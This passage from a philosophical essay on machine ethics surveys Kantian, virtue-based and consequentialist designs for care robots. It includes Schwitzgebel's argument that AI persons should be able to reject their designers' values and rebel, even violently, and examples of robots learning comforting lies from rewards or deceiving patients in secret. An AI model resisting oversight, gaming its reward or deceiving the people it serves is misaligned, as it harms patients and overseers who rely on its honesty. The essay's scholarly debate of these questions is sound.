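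Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, distinguishes three views of how a machine built to apply such a test would reason. On one view, it deduces what to do directly from the facts. On another, it uses nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. The care robot might infer that it should not disclose a diagnosis, then withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the person asking is the patient. On the third view, ethical deliberation is like revising beliefs. When the robot considers a new maxim that clashes with those it already holds, it has to work out which to give up.

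*Deontological Machine Ethics* raises the possibility that Kant's test would be too weak, forbidding only obviously contradictory maxims. The maxim "Lie to patients whenever the truth is painful" does not contradict itself as worded. It fails the test only because universal lying would undermine patients' trust, and someone has to give the machine that information. Designers can supply subsidiary maxims and other supporting rules, but the machine's verdicts will then depend heavily on those additions.

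In 2019, the operations researcher John Hooker and the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim tried to avoid the conflict between freedom and reliability by arguing that a truly autonomous machine is necessarily ethical. On their account, an agent acts autonomously when it acts for coherent reasons, and ethical principles state what coherence requires. One principle, close to Kant's universal-law test, requires that the agent could still achieve its purpose if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. This principle also rules out the comforting lie.

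Their view has some support in Kant, who denied that freedom consists in the ability to choose for or against the moral law. He thought that a perfectly good will, such as God's, would be free even though it could not do wrong. If so, the first premise of Tonkens's argument needs more defence. But Kant's perfect will does right because of its own reason, whereas Tonkens's machine does right because its programmers left it no alternative. Hooker and Kim also allow that people may have obligations to autonomous machines, so their approach does not settle the question of rights.

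If a machine that merely applies Kantian rules has no more dignity than a calculator, its makers wrong nobody by using it, and that question does not arise. Tonkens can reply that it is not a genuine Kantian agent, but this concerns only how to describe the machine, and Kantian ethics does not forbid people to build things that fall short of moral agency. The designers can still call it Kantian because its rules come from Kant, though its truthfulness would lack the moral worth that Kant found in a person who tells the truth because it is right.

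### Tonkens on virtuous machines

Some machine ethicists found virtue ethics appealing as an alternative. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen called it a promising framework for artificial moral agents. Tonkens replied in 2012 that creating and using autonomous machines built on this framework violates some of its own central tenets. He did not dispute that engineers might succeed in building them.

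Part of Tonkens's case concerns flourishing. The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse explains what is good for a living thing partly by the kind of thing it is. Tonkens takes from her the idea that an entity's flourishing depends on its purpose, and applies it whether that purpose comes from nature or a manufacturer. Nobody needs to worry about whether machines flourish while they are mere tools. But Tonkens argues that once they are moral agents, their flourishing matters, and the people who build them have also decided what that flourishing consists of.

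Tonkens also thinks it may be wrong to assign duties to autonomous machines without their consent, just as it is usually wrong to make autonomous people act against their will. Companies were already selling simple sex robots in 2012. If makers built successors that were autonomous in other respects but unable to refuse sex, he writes, the result would be "forced concubinage". A combat robot that could not refuse to fight would be in a similar position to a conscript. Tonkens notes that Aristotle considered a courageous death in battle the noblest kind, but a robot may be incapable of courage, and replacing soldiers with robots leaves people fewer chances to show it.

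Virtue ethicists judge such projects by asking what a virtuous person would do, so Tonkens also considers the character of engineers. Engineers may need some virtues that other people do not, but he suggests that no professional role can turn a human vice into a virtue. If it is unjust to create a being for servitude, an engineer cannot defend doing so as good engineering. A legal right to build the machine would not make building it virtuous either. Hursthouse argues that a woman can have a right to an abortion and still act wrongly by exercising it callously, and Tonkens applies the same reasoning to engineers.

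The two parts of the case are in tension. If a machine's flourishing depends on the purpose its makers gave it, then a robot made for war flourishes by fighting well, and its makers do not harm it by sending it to fight. The more control makers have over what counts as a machine's good, the less they can damage that good by giving it the job they designed it for. The objection about consent is therefore stronger, but it does not apply equally to all machines. Sex and combat robots are Tonkens's most persuasive examples because people care a great deal about being able to refuse to have sex or kill. It is less obvious that an engineer would show a vice by building a nursing robot that could change its occupation.

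Tonkens calls it an open question whether makers could solve the problem by giving the robot a say in its own purpose, although he doubts that developers intend to do this. He also accepts that makers could avoid the problem by not giving the robot autonomy, but he thinks this would defeat the goal of machine ethics. His strong conclusion that creating virtuous machines is impermissible therefore depends both on virtue ethics and on what he expects developers to do.

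### Stenseke's artificial virtuous agents

Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, takes the option that Tonkens rejects and proposes machines that carry out some functions of virtue without human-like rationality, autonomy or consciousness. He leaves these capacities out because nobody can build them in the near term, and because a machine that had them might suffer or become a victim of injustice, as Tonkens warned. He wants agents that perform useful roles well, and he accepts that their virtues will differ from those of people. A companion robot for old people, for example, needs different virtues from a self-driving car.

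In his design, a virtue is a node or a network of nodes in an artificial neural network. The simplest version is a perceptron, which multiplies an input *x* by a weight *w*, adds a fixed number *b* called the bias, and triggers an action if the result is above zero:

*w* × *x* + *b* > 0

The machine's equivalent of flourishing is a reward function. Developers choose what the machine should increase, such as praise from other agents or the amount of food it gives away. After each action, one network classifies the outcome, and the reward system strengthens the tendency to act that way if the chosen quantity rose or weakens it if the quantity fell. Stenseke calls this learning from experience "artificial phronesis", after the Greek word for practical wisdom.

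An example with invented numbers shows how this might work in the ward. Suppose that *x* is 1 when a patient asks a direct question, the weight on honesty is 0.4 and the bias is −0.3. The result is 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the robot answers truthfully. Suppose also that its developers reward it for praise and penalise it for blame. The answer distresses the patient, who scolds the robot, and the system lowers the weight to 0.2. The next time a patient asks, the result is 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the robot withholds the truth.

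The example shows how much depends on the choice of reward. A robot rewarded with praise may learn to flatter, and few virtue ethicists would call it honest even while it told the truth. Stenseke offers praise only as one possibility and says little about which values developers should choose. When virtues conflict, as compassion and honesty can when the truth is painful, he suggests that the machine could follow the stronger virtue, a fixed order of priority, or a network trained on labelled examples. All of these leave the difficult moral decisions to the developers. Stenseke also takes up Tonkens's question of who counts as a virtuous engineer, and whether such a person could build an agent more virtuous than its maker.

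The design answers Tonkens if the machine has no experiences and no moral autonomy. Such a machine has no will of the relevant kind, so nobody forces it into a role against its will. Stenseke makes this condition explicit. He thinks developers should for now direct virtuous machines towards human ends, provided that the machines do not suffer and that their makers do not violate their moral autonomy. But the machine is then virtuous only in a thin sense, because full virtue involves feeling and valuing as well as acting. Stenseke acknowledges that he has given up trying to capture the full depth of the theory.

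### Is virtue ethics self-effacing?

Some philosophers separately claim that virtue ethics is self-effacing. Derek Parfit uses this word for a theory according to which people should believe some other theory. In the debate about virtue ethics, the word has a weaker meaning. A theory is self-effacing if, according to it, people should sometimes not act from the considerations that justify their acts.

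The debate goes back to an example Michael Stocker published in 1976. You are in hospital after a long illness, and Smith crosses town to cheer you up. When you thank him, he explains that he came because he thought it was his duty. Most readers feel that he has failed as a friend. A Kantian or a consequentialist can avoid this result by telling Smith to think about you instead of his theory, but Stocker thought that people who live this way separate their motives from their reasons and damage their psychological harmony. Many readers took this as an argument for virtue ethics.

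Simon Keller replied in 2007 that virtue ethics is self-effacing in the same way. Barry (2016) recounts his example in *Schizophrenia and the Virtues of Self-Effacement*. Arthur, Benjamin and Christine are staying in a hut when they see a family of hikers struggling to put up a tent in the wind and rain. All three invite the family in. Arthur does it because the hikers are cold and tired, Benjamin because it is generous, and Christine because it is what a fully virtuous person would do. Arthur seems the most virtuous of the three. Yet Hursthouse defines a right action as what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances, and it is Christine who acts on that thought. Keller concludes that virtue ethicists must tell Christine to stop thinking about what makes her action right.

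Barry disagrees. He sees nothing objectionable in Benjamin's motive, because someone who wants to be generous must want to act out of concern for others. Benjamin may be further from virtue than Arthur, but his commitments don't contradict each other. Barry also borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams. "Act as a virtuous person would" can mean that people should guide themselves by that description, as Christine does, or that they should respond to whatever a virtuous person would respond to, which in this case is the hikers' cold and tiredness. On the second reading, the facts that move Arthur also justify his act.

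Keller had anticipated this reply and argued that rival theories can use it too. Woodcock (2021) develops the point in *Virtue Ethics Must be Self-Effacing to be Normatively Significant*. A Kantian can visit a sick friend out of simple affection, and on reflection recognise the visit as a way of treating the friend as an end. Imagining a person so wise that she never needs to consult her theory doesn't help, because real people have to ask whether they are neglecting other obligations, and virtue ethicists must give them something to think about when they do. Woodcock adds that nobody has produced empirical evidence that a gap between reasons and motives is harmful, and suggests that virtue ethicists may be able to accept such a gap.

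Woodcock has the stronger argument, at least on whether virtue ethics has an advantage over its rivals. But the dispute gives designers no reason to think that virtue ethics forbids a virtuous machine, and a machine with no inner life has no psychological harmony to lose. The dispute does bear on what designers should build. A care robot that searches for the act a virtuous nurse would perform resembles Christine, while one that responds directly to a patient's fear resembles Arthur. Stenseke favours the second design. In his example, a robot lifeguard saves a drowning person because it has a courageous disposition, without first reasoning about what courage requires.

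### Schwitzgebel on safe and aligned AI persons

Tonkens's argument about virtue ethics left a difficulty. If makers can decide what counts as flourishing for a machine, they might build one that loves its work and would consent to anything they asked. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that this would still be wrong if the machine were a person. His main example is Klara, an artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara has human-like intelligence and emotions, and nothing makes her happier than serving the girl she belongs to. Schwitzgebel calls her creation an atrocity because her manufacturers designed a person who cannot properly value herself as the equal of other persons.

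By his strict definitions, an AI system is safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, aligned if its goals match human goals, and a person if it has moral standing similar to a human being's. He argues as follows.

1. Safe and aligned AI systems cannot reject their designers' values or rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI system with human-like moral standing should be able to do both.
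3. Therefore no AI system with human-like moral standing should be safe and aligned.

One could object that Klara is able to rebel but never wants to. Schwitzgebel addresses this case with a second version of the argument, in which persons should have a tendency to reconsider their designers' values and an inclination to resist oppression, and safe and aligned systems lack both.

The second premise rests on the value of self-respect. Schwitzgebel asks readers to imagine a being that does not recognise its own moral worth, then to imagine that it does, with everything else unchanged. He thinks the change makes the world better. He also argues that people who recognise everyone's worth except their own make an arbitrary exception. Kantians already count self-respect as a duty, and Aristotle placed proper pride between vanity and excessive humility, so the argument gives followers of both theories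 a reason to object to happy servants. Schwitzgebel doubts he can persuade classical utilitarians, who may welcome a world with vast numbers of delighted AI slaves because it would contain so much pleasure.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends AI servants by arguing that people can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, so an AI system could too. Schwitzgebel agrees, but only about workers who take their own interests seriously. He describes a custodian at his university who has cleaned the student cafeteria since the 1980s, enjoys talking to professors, and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. The custodian would not give up the motorcycle merely because somebody else wanted it, and he would leave if the job became bad enough. A robot like him would be neither safe nor aligned in Schwitzgebel's sense. A soldier may admirably die to save a child, but dying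 to save the child's left hand would be a mistake, and a fully safe AI person would have to make even that sacrifice.

The argument is convincing against this extreme kind of safety but weaker against a more modest standard. A care robot might refuse humiliating orders, insist on time for its own projects and leave a hospital that mistreated it, yet never injure a patient or deceive anyone for its own gain. It would not be safe by Schwitzgebel's definition, but most patients would be satisfied with a human nurse who behaved like that. Violence raises a harder question, because Schwitzgebel thinks that AI persons should be ready to rebel violently if people oppress them badly enough, and a powerful system might misjudge whether they had. He takes the risk seriously and allows an exception if creating one safe and aligned person were the only way to save humanity.

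Unlike Tonkens, Schwitzgebel would permit the creation of artificial persons if their makers gave them adequate self-respect and the freedom to develop their own values, a position close to White's. His argument counts against the project that Tonkens attributes to machine ethicists, building a moral agent that never goes wrong and always does its job. Under his argument, designers may still make a system as safe and aligned as they like if it lacks whatever would give it human-like moral standing.

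### If the machine is not a moral patient

A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. A human infant is one, although it cannot yet act rightly or wrongly. The arguments in this debate rely at different points on the machine being a moral patient.

| Argument | Step that fails if the machine is not a moral patient | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tonkens on Kantian machines | Makers treat the machine merely as a means and deny it the rights they owe it | The machine is not a genuine Kantian agent |
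| Tonkens on virtuous machines | Makers wrong the machine by giving it a role without its consent | A virtuous engineer may have other reasons not to build it |
| Keller on self-effacement | None | The claim about human motives is unaffected |
| Schwitzgebel on AI persons | The machine should have self-respect and be able to rebel | Nothing, since he allows designers to build such machines |

The surviving part of the argument about virtuous machines could still rule out some products. Kant thought that people have no duties to animals, but that being cruel to animals damages a person's capacity to treat other people well. A virtue ethicist might object on similar grounds to a sex robot that pretends to resist. This objection depends on how people use a machine and how that use affects their character, so it is no reason to object to every machine that follows virtue ethics. A gentle care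 robot would probably be acceptable.

Tonkens writes that moral patienthood necessarily accompanies moral agency, and that it would be inconsistent to deny respect to moral agents merely because they are not human. This is plausible for full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will, but much less so for a program that applies moral rules to medical records and has no experiences. Such a program could make morally significant choices without having any interests of its own, so the prohibitions that Tonkens derives from the wrong done to the machine would not apply to it.

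The two kinds of machine are hard to tell apart. White imagines a household robot that stops sweeping to rescue a neighbour's cat from a fire. The rescue looks like moral concern, but a cunning robot might have started the fire to appear heroic. Some philosophers still judge by behaviour, holding that a machine has moral status if it functions like other beings that have it. Others base moral status on the relationships people form with a machine. Stenseke notes that a virtuous machine might have moral status on either view even without consciousness. If either view is correct, designers cannot be sure that leaving consciousness out will avoid the problem.

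Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will settle what gives a being moral standing, or how to detect it in a machine, within twenty years, and he calls even a century optimistic. Until then, people may sacrifice real human interests for nothing by granting rights to a machine that has no moral standing, or do grave wrong by denying rights to one that has it. He therefore advises designers not to create systems whose moral standing is in doubt, and to make a system safe and aligned only if they know that it lacks human-like moral standing. By this advice, the hospital may use an obedient care robot that is clearly a mere tool, but should not order one so sophisticated that its makers cannot tell whether it has moral standing.

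## The case that consequentialism may advise against building consequentialist machines

Tonkens's arguments about Kantian ethics and virtue ethics rest largely on the claim that makers wrong their machine. Consequentialism has no special ban on making a servant or using someone merely as a means. It permits designers to build a machine as long as no alternative would have better results, and one alternative is to build a machine that follows different standards. A consequentialist could therefore conclude that designers ought not to build a machine that always tries to produce the best outcome, because a machine that simply told the truth and kept its promises would have better results.

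This conclusion concerns machines that use consequentialism as a decision procedure, and designers may still use consequentialism as the criterion for choosing a machine's rules. The argument comes from work on human beings. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked what it shows about a theory if people do worse by its own standards when they try to follow it.

### Theories that defeat their own aims

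Parfit begins with the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's one supremely rational aim is that his life go as well as possible for him. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if that person's attempts to achieve the aims it gives him make things worse, on the whole, by the standard of those aims.

This can happen through incompetence. A thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it may often misjudge his chances and go to prison. Parfit sets such cases aside because the fault is the thief's, not the theory's. He is interested in people who never choose the worse act and still end up worse off because of their dispositions.

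His main example is about trust. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself, and a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He knows that he will not pay her once he is home, because paying will then be worse for him than not paying. She can see that he is lying, so she does not take him, and he spends the night in the desert.

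Parfit argues that the man could not simply decide to keep the promise, even though deciding to would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do when the time comes. The man needed to be trustworthy already, which means being disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him.

The example works even if the man is not selfish. Suppose he is a devoted consequentialist who would give the reward to famine relief as soon as he reached home, because the money would do more good there. If the other driver wants to be paid, she has no more reason to believe him than if he were selfish.

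### A world of pure do-gooders

Consequentialism gives everyone the same aim, that outcomes be as good as possible. Parfit calls a theory indirectly collectively self-defeating if, when several people try to achieve its aims, the result is worse by the standard of those aims. He uses the term "pure do-gooder" for someone who is always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. He thinks a world of pure do-gooders would probably be worse than a world of people with certain other motives, even if the do-gooders never chose the wrong act.

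One reason is that most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, because they would spend most of their time trying to improve the world as a whole. Another reason is self-deception, since someone who wants a rival dead finds it easy to believe that the death would be for the best. Parfit thinks it is better for people to be strongly disposed not to kill unless they believe that killing would make the outcome very much better. He makes similar but weaker claims about deception and coercion.

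Parfit admits that this is partly a factual matter and that he is assuming the facts, not proving them. He also compares a world of pure do-gooders with the best that human nature allows, not with the world as it is. So much suffering is easy to prevent that a few more pure do-gooders might improve things now, even though a whole population of them would not. Likewise, designers who test one maximising robot on a ward full of devoted nurses may learn little about what would happen if copies of it replaced all the nurses.

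### Why Parfit thinks the theory survives

If a world of pure do-gooders would be worse, then by consequentialist standards people ought not to become pure do-gooders. The harm would come from a disposition they ought to have avoided, so Parfit concludes that consequentialism does not fail in its own terms. He compares it to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate, and whose advice is not to blame if the patient refuses and dies.

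Consequentialists who follow this advice will sometimes knowingly do wrong. Parfit's example is Clare, who has one of the best sets of motives a human being can have, including a strong love for her child. She gives her child some benefit when she could have given a much greater one to a stranger. She acts wrongly by her own theory, but it would also be wrong for her to rid herself of the love that made her do it. Parfit calls this "blameless wrongdoing".

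Critics may object that no acceptable theory can tell people to cause themselves to do what it counts as wrong. Parfit replies with a case in which a man's enemy will kill the man's children unless he lets the enemy film him in an obscene act. The man knows that the enemy will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. Even most opponents of consequentialism would agree that he ought to permit the filming, so they too must accept that people sometimes ought to cause their own later wrongdoing.

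Consequentialism might even be self-effacing in Parfit's strong sense, meaning that following it would require people to stop believing it. For example, people who think theft is wrong in itself may steal less than people who think it is wrong only when it does harm. Parfit thinks this would not show that consequentialism is false. He imagines that Satan makes belief in the best moral theory, whichever it is, have bad effects by that theory's own standards. People would then have a reason not to believe the theory, but it would be no less correct. He accepts that this reply may not satisfy philosophers who regard morality as a social product, since many of them think a moral theory must be one that everyone can publicly accept.

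He doubts, in any case, that consequentialism would tell everyone to stop believing it. If everyone forgot it, nobody could revise the new morality when circumstances changed, even if that morality had begun to make nuclear war more likely. He suggests that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and step in only if the majority's morality became disastrous.

Designers could do the consequentialist reasoning themselves and leave it out of the machine. For example, they could give a care robot a fixed rule against deception, watch the results, and change the rule if the results turned bad. This would be far easier than changing people's beliefs, for which Parfit suggests mass hypnosis.

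Parfit's defence of consequentialism does not support building machines that maximise good outcomes. The defence works only because consequentialism implies that people should avoid dispositions that do harm, and it equally implies that designers should avoid giving such dispositions to robots.

### How lost trust can outweigh better choices

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital can install either of two care robots to handle 1,000 cases. The rule-keeping robot never deceives patients and always keeps its promises, and each case it handles is worth 10. The maximising robot breaks these rules whenever it calculates that doing so would be better. It is right to break them in 50 cases, which adds 1 to the value of each. But patients know how it makes decisions, so they tell it less about their symptoms and waste time checking what it tells them, which lowers the value of every case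 by 0.1.

| Robot | Basic value | Gain from exceptions | Loss of trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-keeping | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Maximising, and patients know it | 10,000 | 50 | −100 | 9,950 |
| Maximising, and patients cannot tell | 10,000 | 50 | 0 | 10,050 |

If patients know which robot they have, a consequentialist should choose the rule-keeping one. The loss of trust is only 1 per cent of the value of a case, but it affects all 1,000 cases, while breaking the rules helps in only 50. The two robots would do equally well if the loss were 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 per case.

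The result could easily go the other way. If the robot handled only the 50 exceptional cases, it would gain 50 and lose just 5. So the argument from trust is strongest for machines that do a lot of routine work and weaker for those that handle only rare emergencies.

If patients cannot tell the robots apart and suspect nothing, the maximising robot scores highest, with 10,050. Parfit's driver would also have got home if he had been able to lie without blushing. Unlike him, a company can decide how much to reveal about its robots.

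Patients may also suspect that some robots are maximisers without knowing which. Imagine 100 hospitals with one robot each, where trust in every robot falls in proportion to the number of maximisers. If one hospital switches to a maximising robot, each case at every hospital loses 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.001. That hospital gains 50 from the exceptions and loses 1 in trust, a net gain of 49. The other 99 hospitals lose 1 each, so the total across all hospitals falls by 50. A hospital that cares only about its own patients has a reason to switch, but if all 100 switch, each ends up with 9,950, down from 10,000.

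A consequentialist would not switch, because consequentialists count the patients in all 100 hospitals. This gives the theory an advantage over any morality that tells each hospital to put its own patients first. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell highlights Parfit's argument that common-sense morality is at greater risk of damaging self-defeat than impartial consequentialism. Common-sense morality gives people different aims, such as caring for their own children, and if each person does what best achieves their own aims, everyone may achieve them less well.

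Parfit argues that consequentialism cannot defeat itself in this direct way. If people's acts together produce the best possible outcome, each person has done what the theory requires. But consequentialists can still fail to reach that outcome. In one of his examples, two agents each choose among three acts. If both choose the first act, the outcome is only third-best, yet neither can improve it by changing alone. To reach one of the best outcomes, one agent must switch to the second act and the other to the third. Two maximising robots that predicted each other perfectly might both keep choosing the first act, whereas a rule that assigned each robot its act would solve the problem.

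### The temptation of secrecy

The highest total in the table goes to a maximising robot that patients mistake for a rule-keeping one, so a consequentialist hospital has a reason to install such a robot without telling patients that it maximises. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted a similar conclusion about people, in a passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*. Sidgwick thought that rules such as truthfulness generally promote happiness but have justified exceptions. If utilitarians announced the exceptions, they might weaken the rules among people who would misuse the exceptions. He concluded that it could be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly.

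Sidgwick saw that this doctrine applies to itself. He wrote that utilitarians should avoid publicising their view that an otherwise wrong act can be right if nobody learns of it. He also thought they might reasonably want most people to stay away from utilitarianism altogether, because its calculations are so complex and indefinite that most people would get bad results from them.

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, calls this view "Government House utilitarianism" because of its colonial associations. It divides society into an elite who understand the justification of the rules and a majority who simply live by them. R. M. Hare tried to avoid this division by placing both levels of thinking in one person, who reasons as a utilitarian in calm moments and otherwise follows simple, deeply held principles. Williams thinks this also fails, because loyalty and truthfulness are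 effective only in people who value them for their own sake. The person Hare describes would therefore have to forget his utilitarian beliefs when acting.

If the designers hold the theory and the robot follows the rules, nobody has to forget the theory. But this arrangement comes close to Government House utilitarianism, because a few experts understand the reasons for the rules and many patients live with the results. Patients can judge the rules for themselves if the hospital publishes them along with the reasons, but Williams's criticism applies in full if the hospital publishes a rule against deception and secretly programs exceptions into the robot.

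In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick against Williams. A Polish version of their article, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), illustrates Sidgwick's claims with four examples. People who believe everyone should give away all they can spare may publicly recommend giving 10 per cent, if that request raises more money. An officer may teach a few people how to break terrorists psychologically while ordering everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. A general may quietly spare a deserter who has small children, even though doing so publicly would encourage other fathers to desert. A surgeon may be right to kill one patient and use the organs to save four others, provided nobody ever finds out.

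Most people will find the surgeon's act monstrous, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer try to explain why. Patients who knew that doctors might kill them for their organs would be afraid to go to hospital, and doctors who believed that such killings could be justified would become more arrogant. They conclude that an absolute rule against such killings is justified in the real world, and that the killing is right only in an imaginary case where it is certain to stay secret and the surgeon will not go on to kill in riskier circumstances.

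Robots are unlikely to meet these conditions. A surgeon acting alone might never tell anyone, but engineers, managers and auditors may all know what a robot's program allows. Any exception would also apply to every patient in similar circumstances, in every hospital that uses the robot. So even someone who accepts the defence of secrecy has a strong reason not to build secret exceptions into a care robot.

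Small deceptions may be more tempting. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite a Catholic textbook of medical ethics on the case of a feverish patient who asks for his temperature when the truth might upset him. The nurse may reply that it is normal today, silently adding "for someone in your condition". A programmer could easily give a robot the same trick, but a patient who heard about it could no longer be reassured by being told that his temperature was normal.

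People may also lose trust in someone who defends secrecy, even if that person has not deceived them. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer came to recommend giving roughly 10 per cent of one's income, much less than he had once called obligatory. Caplan suspects that Singer misstates what utilitarianism requires because the truth would alienate people. Singer may simply have changed his mind, but his defence of secrecy makes that hard for him to prove. A robot known to be consequentialist would have the same difficulty, because it might promise never to lie whether or not it meant to keep the promise.

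Some consequentialists reject secrecy on principle. In *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker (2010) defends his earlier view that moral rules must be suitable for people to acknowledge publicly, teach and use in justifying themselves to others. A designer who agrees cannot choose the secret maximiser, however much good it would do. De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that if Hooker rules out secrecy altogether, his theory is not really consequentialist. They have a point, since a theory that forbids secrecy even when secrecy would produce the best outcome no longer judges everything by outcomes.

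### Which of Parfit's reasons apply to machines

Parfit's argument from happiness mostly does not apply to machines. A human do-gooder gives up friends, family and absorbing work, but a robot with no experiences loses nothing without them. Designers may also be able to give robots motives that humans cannot have. Parfit remarks that things might go better if parents' love for their children switched off whenever other people's lives were at stake, but human love does not work like that. A companion robot could put its owner first on ordinary days and treat everyone equally in a fire. The best motives for a robot may therefore be closer to pure do-gooding than those for a person. This assumes that designers can reliably produce the motives they choose, which is harder when a machine learns its behaviour from examples.

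The argument from self-deception applies to robots in a different form. A robot won't misjudge an act because it wants a rival dead, but a maximiser that compares many uncertain options will tend to pick one whose value it has overestimated. If deceiving the patient is among those options, the robot will sometimes choose it by mistake. Designers could reduce such mistakes by applying Parfit's remedy for people, letting the robot break an important rule only when the apparent gain is very large.

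Ordinary mistakes matter more to designers than they did to Parfit, who ignored incompetence because he was asking whether it counts against a theory. Designers are asking what to build, and they must expect the machine to make mistakes. Suppose that patients trust the maximising robot completely, but that it sometimes breaks a rule when it should not, losing 3 each time. If it does this in 17 of the 950 ordinary cases (less than 2 per cent), it loses 51, which is more than the 50 it gained from the genuine exceptions.

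People can also exploit a machine that breaks rules for good reasons by giving it false reasons. A nephew who wants his aunt to change her will might persuade the robot that a small lie about her other relatives would spare her a painful quarrel. This argument would not work on a robot that never deceives patients.

People can exploit a maximiser more directly by threatening it. In another of Parfit's examples, a man is the slave of someone who threatens to blow them both up whenever he disobeys. The man frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats and cannot hide this, so that threatening him becomes pointless. One day his former master forgets this, demands a coconut under the same threat, and kills them both when he refuses. A maximising robot that gave in whenever that was the lesser evil would invite threats. A robot that always refused would attract fewer, but its refusals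 would occasionally lead to disaster.

Better engineering could make robots less prone to error and harder to manipulate, but patients would still distrust a robot that lied only when lying really was best for everyone.

### Grau on integrity and the separateness of persons

Grau (2010) asks in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* whether two familiar objections to utilitarianism apply to robots. He uses the film *I, Robot*, whose hero, Del Spooner, hates robots because one saved him from drowning and left a young girl to die. Spooner had a 45 per cent chance of survival and the girl had 11 per cent. A utilitarian might still have tried to save the girl, who had most of her life ahead of her, if her survival was worth more than about four times as much as his (45 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.1). But Grau thinks Spooner's real objection is that the robot made a calculation at all.

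Bernard Williams had a similar complaint about human utilitarians. If a man can save either his wife or a stranger, he should save his wife because she is his wife. If he also needs to think that morality permits this, he has "one thought too many". Williams believed utilitarianism undermines people's integrity by requiring them to set aside the commitments that make them who they are.

Grau finds this objection powerful against human utilitarians but thinks it does not apply to robots, because designers largely decide whether a robot has any commitments that could conflict with impartial morality. He adds that designers may have a duty to leave such commitments out, since it could be wrong to create a robot that cares whether its life is meaningful and then require it to sacrifice its own projects for the general good.

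The other objection concerns the people the robot affects. John Rawls argued that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, because it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss as if both belonged to a single life. Grau gives the example of a doctor who kills a healthy but lonely man and uses his organs to save five people. The killing violates the man's rights whether a human or a robot does it, so Grau concludes that designers should not build robots that treat people this way.

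This second objection is a reason to reject utilitarianism, not a utilitarian reason against building utilitarian robots. A utilitarian could accept the same ban on taking organs because it preserves patients' trust. But if nobody will ever find out, the killing is still wrong on Grau's view, while de Lazari-Radek and Singer must say that it is right.

Grau is more sympathetic to utilitarianism as a guide to how robots treat one another. He suggests that robots with feelings but no individual identity would resemble many animals, and that it may be acceptable to sacrifice one of them for the greater good of the others. He makes an exception for robots whose psychology is very similar to human psychology. On this view, the hospital's robots could follow strict rules with patients and still decide by total benefit which of them should go into a burning ward. Robots that shared a single aim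 would also have less trouble trusting one another, because they would have little to gain by deception.

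## The case for choosing one theory anyway

When a patient asks a care robot whether she is dying, the robot will do something, even if its designers have refused to choose between moral theories. It may tell her the truth, lie, change the subject or call a nurse, and each response puts some moral considerations ahead of others. Defenders of a single theory argue that designers cannot avoid building in a moral standard, so they should choose one openly and apply it throughout.

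### Every design contains a standard

Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that reinforcement learning, a training method that looks neutral, follows the reasoning of hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by how much pleasure it produces. A reward signal scores the immediate result of each act, a value function estimates how much reward will follow in the longer run, and a policy selects acts accordingly. The machine's only objective is to collect as much reward as possible. If Roff is right, engineers who use the method have already chosen a moral theory, whether or not they meant to.

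This goes too far. A program rewarded for winning at chess maximises something other than well-being, and designers could equally well reward a robot for never lying. Still, the choice of rewards can settle moral questions without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital gives its robot 1 point for each patient who stays calm and deducts 3 points for each lie that the staff detect. If they detect one lie in five, a comforting lie earns 1 point and loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so the robot will learn to lie even though nobody at the hospital decided that it should. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that reducing ethical aims to a single reward invites perverse incentives and hides trade-offs.

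If the designers had written an explicit standard into the program, an ethics committee could have read it, worked out what it implied for comforting lies, and asked for a change. This advantage is greatest in top-down designs. A developer can also write a theory into a language model's instructions, but that doesn't guarantee the model follows it.

None of this shows that the standard should be a single theory. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that choosing a theory, implicitly or explicitly, is a value-laden decision, and the same is true of choosing a combination. A robot that gave honesty and kindness separate, published weights would also be open to inspection. Defenders of a single theory therefore need another reason, and their main one is consistency.

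### Della Foresta's case for consequentialism

Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that a machine's ethics must be computable and give predictable verdicts, and that consequentialism best meets both requirements. It ranks outcomes on a single scale, so the machine never faces conflicting duties.

In his example, two self-driving cars are in adjacent lanes of a crowded motorway. Car A carries five people and car B carries one. A third car careens towards A. Whether A brakes, accelerates or does nothing, at least five people will probably be seriously injured. But A and B can communicate, and B can run itself off the road so that A can move into its lane. This would sacrifice one passenger and spare five, so two cars programmed to follow consequentialism would immediately coordinate to do it. If B's manufacturer had instead programmed it to protect its own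 passenger in all situations, which might sell better, B would stay in its lane.

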